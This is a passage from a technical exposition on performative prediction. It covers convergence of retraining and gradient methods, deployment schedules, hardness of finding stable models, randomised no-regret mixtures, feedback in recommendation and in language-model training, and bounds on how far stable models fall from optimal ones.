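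Without strong convexity, several models may fit the data equally well, so G(θ) becomes a set of models. Continuity ensures that these sets don't change too abruptly, and convexity ensures that they have no gaps. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to set-valued functions, then guarantees that some θ belongs to G(θ).

In the linear example, G is −1 for positive θ and 1 for negative θ. At θ = 0 the outcome is 0 and every model has the same loss, so G(0) is the whole interval from −1 to 1. On a graph, this interval is a vertical line that connects the two halves and crosses the diagonal at the stable model. In the health ministry example, the outcome itself jumps at 50%. No forecast leads to an outcome that all forecasts fit equally well, so the graph has no connecting line and there is no stable forecast.

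Whether a stable model exists, and which one it is, can also depend on the range of values the bank can use. When y = 1 + θ, no model on the whole number line is stable. But if the bank can only use values from 0 to 10, then 10 is stable, because the outcome is 11 and 10 is the closest available value.

### Learning from samples

So far, we have assumed that the bank can fit each model to the entire distribution. In practice it has a limited sample, and Perdomo and colleagues first dealt with this by requiring a sample large enough to be close to the true distribution in earth mover's distance. If ρ is below ½, retraining then gets within a distance δ of the stable model with high probability. But the number of examples needed per round grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. With ten features, halving δ multiplies the required sample by about 2,000.

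Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, removed this exponential growth by analysing stochastic gradient descent. This method doesn't solve for the best fit. It draws one example z from D(θₖ) and takes a small step that reduces the loss on that example:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ∇ℓ(z; θₖ),

where ηₖ is the step size. They proved that it converges to the stable model whenever ρ is below 1, provided the gradients aren't too noisy. They also showed that ρ = 1 is the exact limit for gradient descent without sampling noise, if the stable model is in the interior. The earlier proof by Perdomo and colleagues had needed a stricter condition.

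The method works even though every step changes the distribution that supplies the next example. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, explain why by comparing the bank's steps with those it would take on the equilibrium problem, which is to minimise the loss on the fixed distribution D(θ_PS). The bank can't sample from this distribution because it doesn't yet know θ_PS. But smoothness and sensitivity limit the resulting error in its gradient to εβ‖θ − θ_PS‖, and strong convexity makes the correct gradient at least γ‖θ − θ_PS‖ long. The error is therefore at most ρ times the length of the correct gradient.

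If ρ is below 1, the bank's average step therefore points less than 90 degrees away from the correct direction. With ρ = 0.6, the angle is at most about 37 degrees. The error also shrinks as the model approaches θ_PS, whereas a constant error would make the method converge to the wrong point.

In the coin example, the correct gradient is 2(θ − θ_PS) and the bank's average gradient is 2(1 − ε)(θ − θ_PS). With ε = 0.25, the bank always moves in the right direction, but its steps are three-quarters as long.

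### How often to deploy

In ordinary learning, updating a model and deploying it needn't be separate decisions, but here they are, because only deployment changes the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two policies. Under greedy deployment, the bank releases a new model after every example. Under lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data from the same deployed model before releasing the result.

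For greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable model after k steps is at most

M / ((γ − εβ)²k + 8L²),

where M and L depend on the noise in the gradients, and M also on the starting point. The squared distance falls in proportion to 1/k, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but γ − εβ takes the place of γ. This equals γ(1 − ρ), so feedback in effect flattens the loss. At ρ = 0.9 only a tenth of the curvature remains, and the bound calls for roughly 100 times as many examples as it would without feedback.

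Lazy deployment is closer to full retraining. Between deployments k and k + 1, the bank collects a number of examples proportional to kᵅ, with α chosen in advance. Reducing the expected squared distance to δ takes on the order of 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and, if the first batch is large, about 1/δ^(1 + 1/α) examples. The table gives these figures for δ = 0.0001 but omits constant factors, which could be large.

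| Policy | Deployments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

With faster-growing batches, lazy deployment needs far fewer releases than greedy deployment and not many more examples. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao improved on this with methods whose number of releases grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, without losing sample efficiency. Using somewhat more examples to make fewer releases is often worthwhile for a bank, since each release has engineering costs, customers have to adapt to it, and their response may take time to appear in the data.

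These figures are upper bounds, so they don't show which policy is faster on a given problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested both on estimating an average that shifts with the estimate, using ε = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Convergence on this task requires ε below 1. Greedy deployment did better when the estimate influenced the average weakly, and lazy deployment did better when the influence was strong. This is probably because lazy deployment's updates between deployments all use one fixed distribution, so feedback doesn't slow them down.

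### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining on a simulated bank, using 18,357 borrower records from a Kaggle dataset. About 45% of these borrowers had defaulted. The bank predicts default from ten features with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex.

Applicants can change three of the features: their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real-estate loans. Each applicant wants a low score θ·x′ but incurs a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for changing features from x to x′. Applicants therefore shift the changeable features by −εθ, making the largest changes to the features with the largest weights. These changes don't affect whether they default. In each round, applicants start again from their original records.

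Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε but diverged for large ones. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 was below the theorem's limit, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when applicants respond very weakly. At ε = 0.01, an applicant responds to a weight of 1 on a feature by changing that feature by 0.01, which is a hundredth of its standard deviation.

Convergence is possible well beyond that range. Gradient descent also converged for small ε, although none of the values met the condition that Perdomo and colleagues had proved sufficient. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the simulator with one applicant at a time. Convergence was guaranteed only for ε below about 0.01. They tested ε = 0.001, where greedy deployment did better, and ε = 100, where lazy deployment was much faster. They found the stable model by retraining until it converged, so retraining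 evidently worked even at ε = 100, about 10,000 times the guaranteed limit.

The simulation is less realistic than its real records make it look, because the applicants' response is invented. Every applicant changes their record by the same amount, so under the deployed model all their scores fall equally and their ranking stays the same. In reality, some applicants can manipulate their records more easily than others, which would change the ranking and might make retraining behave quite differently.

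### Can a bank do better than plain retraining?

The proximal point method limits how far the model moves in each round by adding a penalty of ‖θ′ − θₜ‖²/(2η) for moving from the current model θₜ to a new model θ′. In a credit-scoring test by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, plain retraining oscillated wildly, while this method found the stable model for values of η from 1 to 5. They left the theoretical explanation open, but a simple case shows how the penalty can help. Suppose that retraining overshoots, so that each round multiplies the gap between the current model and the stable one by −1.5. With a loss of ½(y − θ)² and η = 1, the penalised fit lies halfway between the old model and the retrained one, so each round multiplies the gap by −0.25 instead.

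Another option is to reuse old data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) study methods that fit each new model to a weighted combination of the datasets from earlier rounds. These methods have the same stable models as plain retraining, because the datasets all come from the same distribution once the model stops changing.

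They proved that the rate ρᵗ is the best possible guarantee for plain retraining under the three conditions. Their example has the loss (γ/2)‖θ − (β/γ)z‖² and data centred on εθ, so each round multiplies the parameters by exactly ρ. They also showed that reusing data can't improve the guarantee beyond about (ρ/2)ᵗ. In the problem they used to show this, each deployment reveals information about only one more parameter, however the bank weights its old data. With ρ = 0.8, plain retraining takes up to 31 rounds to cut the error to a thousandth of its initial size, and no method that reuses data in this way is guaranteed to do it in fewer than about 8.

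Khorsandi and colleagues also report that averaging the last two datasets extends the range of convergence. They use the framework of Mofakhami and colleagues, in which a ratio similar to ρ must be below 1 for plain retraining to converge, and put the new limit at about 1.155. This limit doesn't carry over directly to ρ, because the framework measures sensitivity differently.

The benefit of averaging two rounds seems to depend on the direction of the feedback. If retraining turns each error into −1.1 times the last, averaging makes the errors shrink by about a quarter per round. If the factor is +1.1, the errors still grow by about 7% per round. The ratio can be close to 1.1 in such a case (for example, with a yes-or-no outcome, squared loss and a narrow range of forecasts), which is below the limit of 1.155. But the proof of that limit requires successive changes to shrink, so the limit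 needs some caution as a general claim.

In their own credit-scoring simulation, rejected applicants can redraw their changeable features at random. Averaging two datasets instead of using one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, especially in early rounds. Averaging more datasets reduced it further, but by less and less, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to the number of datasets. The change in loss is only an indirect measure of progress, because a method that alters its model less in each round will tend to cause smaller changes even when it is no closer to the stable model.

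## What happens when the model's influence on the data is strong?

The health ministry that vaccinates only if the published chance of an outbreak is at least 50% leaves retraining with nothing to converge to. In this threshold example, the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome is

y = 0 if θ ≥ ½, and y = 1 if θ < ½.

A forecast of 0 leads to an outbreak, so the best fit to the new data is 1. A forecast of 1 prevents the outbreak, so the best fit is 0 again. If the model is always retrained on the latest data, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and each forecast has a loss of 1, the highest possible.

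The convergence theorem for ρ below 1 doesn't apply here, because no finite sensitivity ε is large enough. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 differ by 0.001 but their outcomes differ by 1, so ε must be at least 1,000, and closer pairs of forecasts would require an even larger ε.

### Cut-offs in schools and medicine

Institutions often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and cite Wisconsin data in which the graduation rate jumps at that point. Doctors do something similar when they treat every patient whose estimated risk is above a cut-off.

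Suppose a school helps any pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%. In a group of pupils with identical records, 50% graduate without help and 80% graduate with it. If the model forecasts 50%, the school helps these pupils and 80% graduate. The school then retrains the model, which now forecasts 80%, so the school withdraws the help and the graduation rate falls to 50%. No forecast is correct, because any forecast below 60% leads to a rate of 80% and any other forecast leads to a rate of 50%.

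Such a cut-off makes one pupil's chance of graduating jump, but the distribution map D(θ) describes all pupils together. If their scores are spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cut-off, so D(θ) changes without a jump, though perhaps quickly. D(θ) does jump if many pupils share a score, as in the group above. Shared scores are likely when a model uses only a few coarse features. Farina and Perdomo therefore go a little too far in treating any such cut-off as a discontinuity in the distribution map.

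### Just above ρ = 1

Retraining can also fail when the data respond smoothly. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example with ρ exactly 1, in which the outcome is y = −θ and the loss is ½(θ − y)². Retraining alternates between θ and −θ, although 0 is stable. The stable model is still easy to find here, because a bank can take the midpoint of two successive models. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that an efficient method for finding a stable model exists whenever ρ is at most 1, provided the bank can compute exact best fits.

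They then showed that even a better method almost certainly cannot work in the worst case when ρ is above 1. Finding a τ-stable model is PPAD-complete even if ρ is at most about 1 + τ/0.0147, which is 1.07 for τ = 0.001. This holds even for the quadratic loss ½‖θ − z‖² and data that shift as an affine function of θ (a linear function plus a constant). In this result, a model is τ-stable if, on its own data, the gain estimated from the slope of the loss is at most τ for a move to any other available model. If the loss is convex, the actual gain is also at most τ.

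PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example uses a huge set of points with arrows between them. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. We know one point where a path starts, and we have to find another point where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because a path through finitely many points has to end. But 100-bit labels allow about 10³⁰ points, and we can look up the neighbors of only one point at a time, so following the path could take longer than the age of the universe.

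A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and we can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is also PPAD-complete, so a fast method for finding stable models would give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, and vice versa. Nobody has found a fast method for either problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

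### How retraining can encode any fixed-point problem

The hardness result is proved by rewriting fixed-point problems as problems of finding a stable model. Let T be a continuous function that maps each available model to an available model, and suppose we want a fixed point, a θ with T(θ) = θ. Suppose also that deploying θ makes every data point equal to T(θ), and let the loss of a model θ′ on a data point z be ½‖θ′ − z‖². The best fit to these data is T(θ), so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of T.

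For this loss, β and γ are both 1, so ρ is just the sensitivity, which equals the factor L by which T can stretch distances. This may be large. To bring ρ close to 1, Anagnostides and colleagues mix in the deployed model:

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), with λ small.

This z equals θ exactly when T(θ) does, so the stable models stay the same. But ρ is now at most 1 − λ + λL, which approaches 1 as λ shrinks. The distance from θ to its best fit is also multiplied by λ, so solving the original problem requires locating the stable model more precisely. The hardness result therefore links how far ρ exceeds 1 to the tolerance τ.

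If the parameters had no limits, we could find a stable model under an affine shift by solving linear equations. In the hard cases, every parameter must lie between 0 and 1, and the equations depend on which parameters are at 0, at 1 or in between at the stable model. With 50 parameters there are 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If a bank can only choose models and learn the best fit to the data each one induces, then in the worst case the number of models it must try grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed tolerance.

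These results concern populations constructed to be difficult. In the credit-scoring simulation, retraining converged far beyond the range where theory guaranteed it. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether stable models are hard to find in ordinary strategic classification, but suspect the problem may be easier there.

### Randomising over several models

There is a way to avoid both problems, the missing stable model and the stable model that is too hard to find. Farina and Perdomo let the deployer choose a model at random from a probability distribution μ, called a mixture. People respond to the model that the deployer draws, so a pupil reacts to the forecast she actually gets. The mixture is τ-stable if, for every available model θ′,

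E[DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, θ′)] ≤ τ, with θ drawn from μ.

If the deployer pools the data from all its draws, no single model has an average loss on that data more than τ below the mixture's.

If the ministry tosses a coin to choose between publishing 49.9% and 50%, its average loss is 0.2505. The best single forecast for the pooled data is 50%, with a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is 0.0005-stable. The ministry can make the gap between these losses as small as it likes but can't eliminate it. Only the optimal forecast, exactly 50%, has a performative risk as low as 0.25. But if the ministry always publishes 50%, there is never an outbreak, and a forecast of 0 would have no loss on the resulting data.

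The mixture is stable only if the forecaster pools the data from all its forecasts. There are no outbreaks on the days when it publishes 50%, so if it used only those days, it would have reason to retrain. A mixture can therefore be stable even if every model in it is far from stable.

### No-regret learning

Farina and Perdomo find stable mixtures with methods from online learning. In this setting, a learner chooses a model θₜ in each round, then sees an example zₜ and incurs the loss ℓ(zₜ; θₜ). Its regret after T rounds is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight:

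Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, Regret/T, approaches zero whatever examples it gets, even if an opponent picks each example after seeing the model. This guarantee is much stronger than ordinary learning requires, but we need it here because the population also responds after seeing the model.

**Theorem.** Let D be any distribution map, and suppose the loss is bounded. In each round t = 1, …, T, a deterministic no-regret learner chooses θₜ and then receives a sample zₜ from D(θₜ). Then the mixture that picks each of θ₁, …, θ_T with equal probability is (Regret/T)-stable, on average over the samples.

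To see why, choose any rival model θ′. Its advantage over the mixture is

(1/T) Σ [DPR(θₜ, θₜ) − DPR(θₜ, θ′)].

The learner can't observe these expected losses because it sees only one example per round, on which the rival's advantage is ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ′). By the definition of regret, these observed advantages add up to at most Regret. Since the learner fixes θₜ before zₜ is drawn from D(θₜ), each observed advantage is an unbiased estimate of the expected one. The rival's expected advantage, averaged over the T rounds, is therefore at most Regret/T.

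The proof never compares the data from two models, so D can change by any amount between them. Unlike Perdomo's earlier result on randomised forecasts, the theorem allows features to change and covers any loss for which a no-regret learner exists.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is such a learner when the loss is convex and the set of models is bounded. If gradients have length at most 1 and no two models are more than 1 apart, its average regret is at most 1.5/√T, so 22,500 rounds guarantee a 0.01-stable mixture. If the loss is also strongly convex with γ = 1, about 340 rounds are enough with suitable step sizes. A bank that already takes these gradient steps, releasing a new model after every example, only needs to choose at random among its models at the end instead of keeping the last one.

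Convexity still matters. In a later paper, Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the data point is θ itself and the loss is 1 − (θ′ − z)², so models do better the further they are from the data. Every deployed model has a loss of 1, but on the data produced by any mixture of deployed models, either θ′ = 0 or θ′ = 1 has a loss at least ¼ lower. The theorem therefore gives no automatic guarantee for neural networks.

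### Fitting to all past data

For strongly convex losses, an even simpler no-regret method is to fit each model to all the data so far instead of only the latest round's data. In the threshold example, this means forecasting the average of all past outcomes. The first eight rounds, starting from 0, are as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
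| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outcomes keep switching, but each new outcome has less effect on the average, so the forecasts approach ½. The mixture of all forecasts is 0.025-stable after 100 rounds and 0.003-stable after 1,000. Retraining on only the latest data never produces a stable mixture, because a mixture of its forecasts, 0 and 1, has an average loss of 1, while a constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

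The mixture's average performative risk also approaches 0.25, the lowest any forecast can achieve. Farina and Perdomo point out that this is a special feature of the example.

The same proof works when several firms influence one another's data. Narang and colleagues had shown that retraining converges for such firms if the sum of their squared feedback ratios is below 1. Two firms with ratios of 0.6 each meet this condition, but three don't. No-regret learning has no such limit, but it produces a joint mixture, in which the firms' choices of model may be correlated.

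Farina and Perdomo also extend the result to populations that remember earlier models. In that case, no fixed model does much better than the learner's sequence of models on the data that the sequence produced. A fixed model used from the start could still have done much better, because it would have produced different data.

### How many deployments does stability take?

Thousands of rounds may be too many for an institution, even though a computer can run them easily. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore look for stable mixtures that take as few deployments as possible. For a convex loss and a model with d parameters, about d log(1/τ) deployments are enough, ignoring smaller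 factors.

Their method searches by elimination.

1. Deploy a model θ from the middle of the region still under consideration, and use the resulting data to estimate the fit term ∇₂DPR(θ, θ), the slope of the loss on those data.
2. Discard the uphill half of the region. Because the loss is convex, no model there can beat θ on the data from θ.
3. Repeat until the region is too small to contain a model that beats all the deployed models by a significant margin, each on its own data.
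4. Calculate weights for the deployed models such that no rival beats their weighted average by more than τ. This requires no further deployments.

Each cut removes at least a fixed fraction of the region's volume. Narrowing the region to a width of about τ in all d directions requires shrinking its volume to about τᵈ times its original value, which takes on the order of d log(1/τ) cuts.

With one parameter, this amounts to repeatedly halving the range of candidate forecasts. In the threshold example, deploying ½ gives an outcome of 0, so the forecaster discards all candidates above ½. Deploying ¼ gives an outcome of 1, so it discards all candidates below ¼. It then tries 3/8, 7/16 and so on. The tenth forecast is about 0.499, and an even mixture of that and ½ is 0.0005-stable. Fitting to all past data was still only 0.003-stable after 1,000 rounds.

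Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case if τ is below roughly 1/d. Most large models don't meet that condition. With a million parameters, d log(1/τ) is in the millions. But the bound for gradient descent, roughly 1/τ² deployments, doesn't grow with d if the gradients and the set of models stay the same size. The elimination method also needs many examples, on the order of d/τ² for convex losses, and it isn't known whether fewer would suffice.

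### Turning a mixture into one model

A bank may not want to randomise, since two applicants with identical records could then get different scores. If ρ is at most 1, Farina and Perdomo show that it can average the parameters of a suitable mixture and deploy the result as a single τ-stable model. The mixture must satisfy a somewhat stricter condition than τ-stability:

E[∇₂DPR(θ, θ)·(θ − θ′)] ≤ τ for every available model θ′.

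This limits the gain that the slopes promise, which for a convex loss is never less than the actual gain.

An example from their paper shows why the stricter condition matters. Deploying a model θ produces the data point z = ⅔θ, on which a model θ′ has a loss of ½(θ′ − z)². The mixture deploys θ = 0 with probability ¼ and θ = 1 with probability ¾. It is exactly stable because its average loss is 1/24, the same as that of the best single model on the pooled data, θ′ = ½. But the average of the mixture, θ = ¾, isn't stable. Deploying it produces a data point of ½, on which it has a loss of 1/32 and the model ½ has zero loss. The only stable single model is 0. The mixture fails the stricter condition because, based on the slopes of the loss, moving to 0 would gain ¼.

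Why does averaging work under the stricter condition? Let m be the mean of the mixture and θ* the best fit to the data from m. Farina and Perdomo show that the most any rival can gain over m, on the data from m, is

τ + ½(εβ − γ)(E‖θ − θ*‖² + E‖θ − m‖²).

The product εβ reflects how much the data change when the bank replaces the mixture with its mean, and γ reflects how much averaging lowers a curved loss. When ρ is at most 1, εβ is at most γ, so the second term can't be positive.

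Given enough examples, the elimination method produces suitable mixtures. Together, the two results give the first method for finding a single stable model from samples when ρ is exactly 1. The method also helps when ρ is just below 1, because the number of deployments it needs doesn't depend on ρ, while the bound for plain retraining grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Above 1, the bank may have to keep randomising. Averaging the two forecasts in the threshold example gives a forecast just below 50%, which guarantees an outbreak.

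### A stable mixture can still have high performative risk

A single stable model is also a stable mixture that always picks the same model. So where a stable model is the worst one available, as in some of the earlier examples, some stable mixture has the same high risk. Randomising makes stability much easier to achieve, but it adds no guarantee of low performative risk.

### Retraining towards a stable signal

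So far, this section has allowed people to respond to the model in almost any way. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) instead assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In one example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place, so people watch them for longer, but watch time also depends on a video's quality, which the model doesn't affect.

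Suppose that if the platform predicts a watch time of f for a video, the average watch time is s + bf. Here s is the signal, which differs between videos and doesn't depend on the model, and b is the strength of the feedback. The platform retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of αf² on the size of its predictions. The next prediction therefore minimises the average of (f − y)² + αf². Setting the slope to zero gives f = (average y)/(1 + α), so

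fₜ₊₁ = (s + b·fₜ)/(1 + α).

This equation has the fixed point s/(1 + α − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + α). Retraining therefore converges if |b| is below 1 + α. The platform can make retraining converge by choosing a large enough α, however strong the feedback is.

For example, let b be 3, which makes the feedback much too strong for plain retraining. Video A has a signal of 1 minute and video B a signal of 2, but the platform starts by predicting 4 for A and 0 for B. The table compares retraining with a penalty (α = 5) to retraining without one.

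| Round | A, α = 5 | B, α = 5 | A, no penalty | B, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.33 | 13 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 40 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 121 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 364 | 80 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.67 | none | none |

With the penalty, B's prediction overtakes A's in the fourth round and is twice as high in the limit, just as B's signal is twice A's. Without the penalty, both predictions grow without bound, and A's stays higher because it started higher.

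Hardt says that retraining recovers only the direction of the signal, meaning the ratios between videos, and not its size. As retraining continues, the platform's prediction for A approaches 0.33 minutes, but visitors watch it for 2 minutes. The predictions are good enough to rank videos but not to forecast watch times.

The limit isn't stable under the original squared loss either. Without a penalty, the stable prediction is s/(1 − b), which is −0.5 for A and −1 for B. These predictions are self-consistent, but watch times can't be negative, and the predictions rank the worse video first. A platform that wants a good ranking should avoid the stable model when b is above 1.

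The platform could skip most of the retraining by solving for b and s. Each change in A's prediction is half the previous one, and this ratio equals b/(1 + α), so b must be 3. Then s = 6 × 2.17 − 3 × 4, which rounds to 1. Noisy data would make these estimates less exact, and the calculation would not isolate b if the feedback changed over time.

If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that this also recovers the direction of the signal for any positive b, unless the starting predictions point in exactly the opposite direction. In his example, clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality. His bound on the error (the tangent of half the angle between predictions and signal) then shrinks by 10% per round, falling to a tenth of its starting value after about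 22 rounds.

The ranking is less reliable when feedback differs between videos. Suppose b is 5 for A and 0 for B, perhaps because A's audience follows recommendations more closely. With α = 5, the limits are 1 for A and 0.33 for B, so the worse video ranks higher. Raising the penalty α to 50 restores the correct order, but it shrinks the predictions to 0.022 for A and 0.039 for B, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. The stable signal s can also include things other than quality, such as a misleading title that attracts viewers wherever the video appears.

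### Language models trained on generated text

Hardt applies the same idea to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. Much new text now comes from such models, so later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Let P* be the distribution of next tokens in real text, Pₜ the distribution that the current model predicts, and m the share of model-generated text in the next training set. A model that fits its training data perfectly then satisfies

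Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − m)P* + mPₜ.

Each round multiplies the difference from real text by m. If 90% of the text comes from the latest model (m = 0.9), the difference still falls to a tenth in about 22 rounds. Hardt concludes that a fairly small amount of real text can stabilise training. The share of real text can even shrink over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite. With no real text, the model stays as it is.

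Keeping old data makes the correction much slower, because the old errors stay in the pool. If each round adds a batch of 10% real and 90% generated text to the pool, the error shrinks only as t^(−0.1) after t rounds, so reducing it to a tenth would take about ten billion rounds. The slowdown matters only if the first model was wrong, since a pool that starts with real text has no error to correct.

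These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they leave out a major cause of model collapse, the decline in quality when models learn from their own output. A phrase that occurs once in a million words will probably be missing from a sample of 100,000 words. A model trained on that sample may never produce the phrase, and then later models trained on its output won't either. Fresh real text can bring the phrase back, but Hardt's equation doesn't give the amount needed.

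## How much worse than the best model can a stable model be?

A stable model's excess risk is PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO), the amount by which its performative risk exceeds the lowest possible. In the coin example, the excess was only about 5% of the stable model's risk, but for the airline it was all of the revenue. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which stable and optimal models lie close together. Miller and colleagues replied that these conditions can guarantee very little.

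### How far apart the two models can be

The result needs one new quantity. A loss is L_z-Lipschitz in the data if changing a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L_z, whichever model we evaluate:

|ℓ(z; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ)| ≤ L_z‖z − z′‖.

The smoothness constant β limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and L_z limits how much it can change the loss itself.

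**Theorem.** If the loss is L_z-Lipschitz in the data and γ-strongly convex in the parameters, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖θ_PS − θ_PO‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The proof compares the performative risks of the stable model θ_PS and the optimal model θ_PO with DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO), the loss of the optimal model on the data the stable model produces. Let d be the distance between the two models.

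- *Stability.* On the data from θ_PS, no model beats θ_PS, and strong convexity makes the loss rise by at least (γ/2)d² on the way to θ_PO. So DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) ≥ PR(θ_PS) + (γ/2)d².
- *Sensitivity.* If we keep evaluating θ_PO but switch to the data it induces itself, the data move by at most εd and the loss changes by at most L_zεd. So DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + L_zεd.
- *Optimality.* PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_PS).

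The first two facts give PR(θ_PS) + (γ/2)d² ≤ PR(θ_PO) + L_zεd. The third then implies (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by (γ/2)d gives the theorem.

The theorem doesn't require ρ to be below 1, so it also covers stable models that retraining would never reach. Kehrenberg and colleagues overstate it when they introduce it as showing when stable and optimal models coincide. It shows only that they are near each other, unless the bound is zero, in which case they coincide.

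### From distance to loss

A bank cares about its losses more than about distances between parameters. Perdomo and colleagues therefore added the assumption that the loss changes by at most L_θ per unit change in the parameters, and obtained an excess-risk bound of 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ. We can do better without the extra assumption, because stability and sensitivity alone already imply

PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ L_zεd − (γ/2)d².

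The right-hand side is a parabola in d. It is zero at d = 0, peaks at d = L_zε/γ and returns to zero at d = 2L_zε/γ. The height of its peak gives

PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ (L_zε)²/(2γ).

This bound is proportional to ε², as the coin example's excess risk roughly was for small ε.

We can check both bounds with the coin example, where μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Suppose θ is at most ½, so that every forecast lies between 0% and 100%. Changing an outcome from 0 to 1 then changes the squared loss by at most 1, so L_z is 1, and γ is 2. The distance bound is 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.133. The excess-risk bound is 0.0156, and the actual excess is 0.0089. Both bounds are useful, and the bank could calculate them without finding the optimal model. However, it would need to know ε, and it can only get a lower bound on ε from the models it has already deployed.

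### How retraining can end at the worst model

Miller and colleagues base their reply on the earlier example with z = εθ and loss −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where the stable model, θ = 0, can be the worst one available. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches 0. Performative risk is −θ²/4, so if θ can lie anywhere between −R and R, the stable model's risk exceeds the best model's by R²/4.

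For example, an imaginary bus company runs θ buses per hour, up to a maximum of 10. Each bus attracts 0.75θ passengers, because people are more willing to rely on a frequent service. If each bus carries z passengers, the company earns θz in fares and pays ½θ² in costs, in suitable units. Each year it chooses the number of buses that would be most profitable if z stayed at its current value.

| Year | Buses per hour | Loss | Loss the company expects after its next change |
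|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −25 | −28.1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | −14.1 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | −7.9 | −8.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | −4.4 | −5.0 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company starts with the best possible service. Each cut looks like an improvement on current data but reduces profit once passengers respond. The company ends up with no buses and no passengers, and given those data, running no buses is the right decision.

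For any ρ between ½ and 1, Miller and colleagues can make the excess risk as large as they like by choosing a large enough R. So even when the feedback ratio is low enough for retraining to converge, the resulting model can be much worse than the best one.

### Why the two results are consistent

The bus company's loss satisfies every condition of the theorem. But one more passenger per bus changes the loss by θ, which can be as large as R, so L_z is R. The distance bound is then 2 × R × 0.75 = 1.5R. No available model is further than R from the stable one, so the bound doesn't exclude any of them.

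The excess-risk bound is more informative. It gives (0.75R)²/2, or about 0.28R², while the actual excess is 0.25R². For any ρ between ½ and 1, the bound exceeds the actual excess by (γ/2)(1 − ρ)²R², so it becomes exact at ρ = 1, where ε = γ/β. Improving the bound in general would therefore require more information than L_z, ε and γ.

So the theorem and the counterexample are consistent. The excess risk is small if L_zε is small compared with the square root of γ, which depends on the application. The feedback ratio doesn't determine this, because it contains β and not L_z.

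A stable model can rank last among the available models even when the bound on its excess risk is small. If R is 0.1, the excess risk in the example is only 0.0025, yet every other available model has lower risk than the stable one.

### Noise that grows with the prediction

One might object that the bus company's loss is negative profit and not a prediction error. Miller and colleagues also give two examples with squared loss. In one, the outcome is normally distributed with a fixed mean μ, but its standard deviation is ε times the size of the forecast:

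D(θ) = N(μ, ε²θ²), with loss ½(z − θ)².

We might imagine a price forecast that attracts more speculators the higher it is, so that the average price stays the same but the swings get larger. The loss of a forecast θ′ on the data from θ is

DPR(θ, θ′) = ½(μ − θ′)² + ½ε²θ².

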